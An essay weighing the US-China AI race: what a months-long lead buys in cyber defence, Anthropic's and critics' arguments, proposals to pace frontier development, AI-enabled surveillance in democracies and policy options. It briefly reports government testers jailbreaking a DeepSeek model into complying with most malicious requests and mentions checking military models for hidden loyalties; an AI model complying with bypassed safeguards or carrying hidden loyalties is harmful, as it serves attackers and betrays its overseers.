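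The value of a few months' lead in AI is easiest to see in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

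The advantage does not last long. Bogaart and colleagues report that by November, GLM-5.3 could break into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying published fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders who get a powerful model six months early can fix a great deal, but only if they use the model and users install the updates.

### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

Anthropic's best argument is that a government controlling the leading model could put a new military capability into use within weeks, before its rivals understood what had changed. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful with what they built. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests,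 compared with 8% for American models.

The best reply is Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He thinks the danger is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances would suddenly matter so little. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. But he accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves and cannot simply stop developing it while China continues.

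These are good questions, and advocates of a lead seldom answer them. But the question about factories also supports their case. China makes most of the world's small drones and has enormous shipyards, so a given advantage in AI could be worth more to China than to a country that would struggle to build drones and ships. Bauschard's doubts also apply to an American lead. If being six months ahead decides very little, the United States has less to fear from China and less to gain from racing it.

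Chinese officials give a different account of what they want. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi’s US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Xi said in Washington that AI should "always be under human control" and warned against a "win-or-lose" rivalry. After the Shenzhen meeting, the state news agency reported that he wanted the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials also say American chip controls are meant to hold China back, which is accurate, since Anthropic and Bessent give the same purpose.

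Nothing in these statements suggests a plan to impose China's political system on other countries. They also contain no promises to Chinese citizens. Keeping AI under human control would not stop a police chief from ordering a system to find petitioners. Officials may still be sincere in some of what they say, because a party that fears losing power has good reason to fear AI systems that nobody can control.

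### Whether a lead buys time

A race could make AI more dangerous for everyone. Developers who think a rival is close behind have reason to cut their tests short, and governments have reason to delay regulation. Anthropic accepts this and concludes that the lead should be long enough that the leader has time to be cautious.

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that work on safety could not keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

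1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He insisted that China must not overtake the democracies in the meantime. As *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes, he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

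If the American lead is three months and China continues at full speed, a six-month pause would put China three months ahead. But Anthropic also maintains that Chinese laboratories keep up largely by copying American models through distillation. If so, they would slow down too once there were no new American models to copy. The more China depends on distillation, the safer it is for American companies to pause. A short pause would give China the lead only if Chinese laboratories can keep advancing without new American models, and in that case a crackdown on copying would be less likely to produce a two-year gap.

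It is also unclear whether anyone with a lead would use it to be more cautious. Trump believes the American lead is a year or more, and he gave this as a reason not to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Anthropic has used a little of its own lead for caution. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

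Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, but the history of nuclear weapons is some evidence against this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. A country that is far behind will tend to see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. Two cases from another technology are not conclusive, but Anthropic gives no example that supports its own view.

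### Power inside democracies

If the United States wins the AI race, the most capable tools of repression will exist there first. A race also tends to put those tools in the hands of security agencies and a few companies, and gives both an excuse for secrecy. Forethought's report, which is mainly about democracies, describes how this could lead to a coup.

Milder abuses are easier to document. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems from conception to use. Two of them, the platform that police use in Xinjiang and the Russian surveillance system Sfera, were in dictatorships. The others were American number-plate cameras, British police vans with facial recognition, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, and the Israeli military system Lavender. The researchers found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and dictatorships,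 in different combinations, though they had expected these features to vary a good deal with the type of government. For example, police gained access to records that other departments had collected, and the people who were supposed to check a system's recommendations often failed to do so.

The researchers also found that scattered systems can be as hard to control as centralised ones. When a company owns the cameras, one agency holds the data and another agency uses it, each can say the others are responsible.

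Six cases are too few to show how common such abuses are, and the researchers chose them partly because enough public information existed about them. Finding the same features in two countries also does not mean that people in both are in equal danger. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a system meant to spot welfare applications that needed investigation, and dropped it after finding that it was biased, whereas people in Xinjiang had no city council to complain to. The comparison is most useful as a warning that if councils, courts and newspapers stopped doing their work, much of the machinery for such abuses would already be in place.

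Ben Buchanan, who later advised President Biden on AI, and Andrew Imbrie made a similar argument in their 2022 book *The New Fire*. They accepted that AI offers dictators obvious advantages, but thought democracies could still decide whether it served or undermined them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to defend themselves except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely, but thought that fully autonomous weapons called for great caution rather than a ban because they also have legitimate uses.

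In February 2026 the Defense Department challenged these limits by demanding the right to use his company's models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lawful uses could still include extensive surveillance, because American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a file on almost anyone. The department had a point too, since voters did not elect Amodei. But a supplier's refusal is not enough to protect citizens from mass surveillance, because the government can find another supplier.

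### What each view recommends

People who fear Chinese military power have the best case for export controls. The controls seem to hold back Chinese AI, though by less than Anthropic hopes, and each month of delay may help defenders repair their software. The main drawback is Chinese retaliation. China controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Washington has so far avoided some harsher measures, such as sanctions on companies that copy American models.

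Controls on frontier chips are a blunt tool against repression inside China. In 2019 the United States tried a narrower one, restricting exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other companies over their part in the surveillance of Xinjiang. The companies survived and kept selling to the police, but such measures at least apply to the firms involved in the surveillance, and they have much smaller downsides than an AI race.

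Negotiation appeals most to those who worry about accidents and loss of control, which threaten both governments. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This modest step would require little trust between the two sides. An agreement to slow down would require far more, because each government would need to know what the other was training and in which data centres. Amodei's embedded evaluators might eventually provide a model for such checks, but China has not agreed to admit any.

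Domestic safeguards are worth having whatever one thinks of China. Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data, and independent inspectors could check military models for hidden loyalties. These measures would barely reduce the American lead in AI. Even if they slowed the security agencies slightly, they would be worth it to anyone who wants the lead in order to protect free government.

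None of this does much for people in China. The United States can help them directly, for example by funding software that bypasses the Great Firewall and news in Chinese, Tibetan and Uyghur. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to end funding for both.
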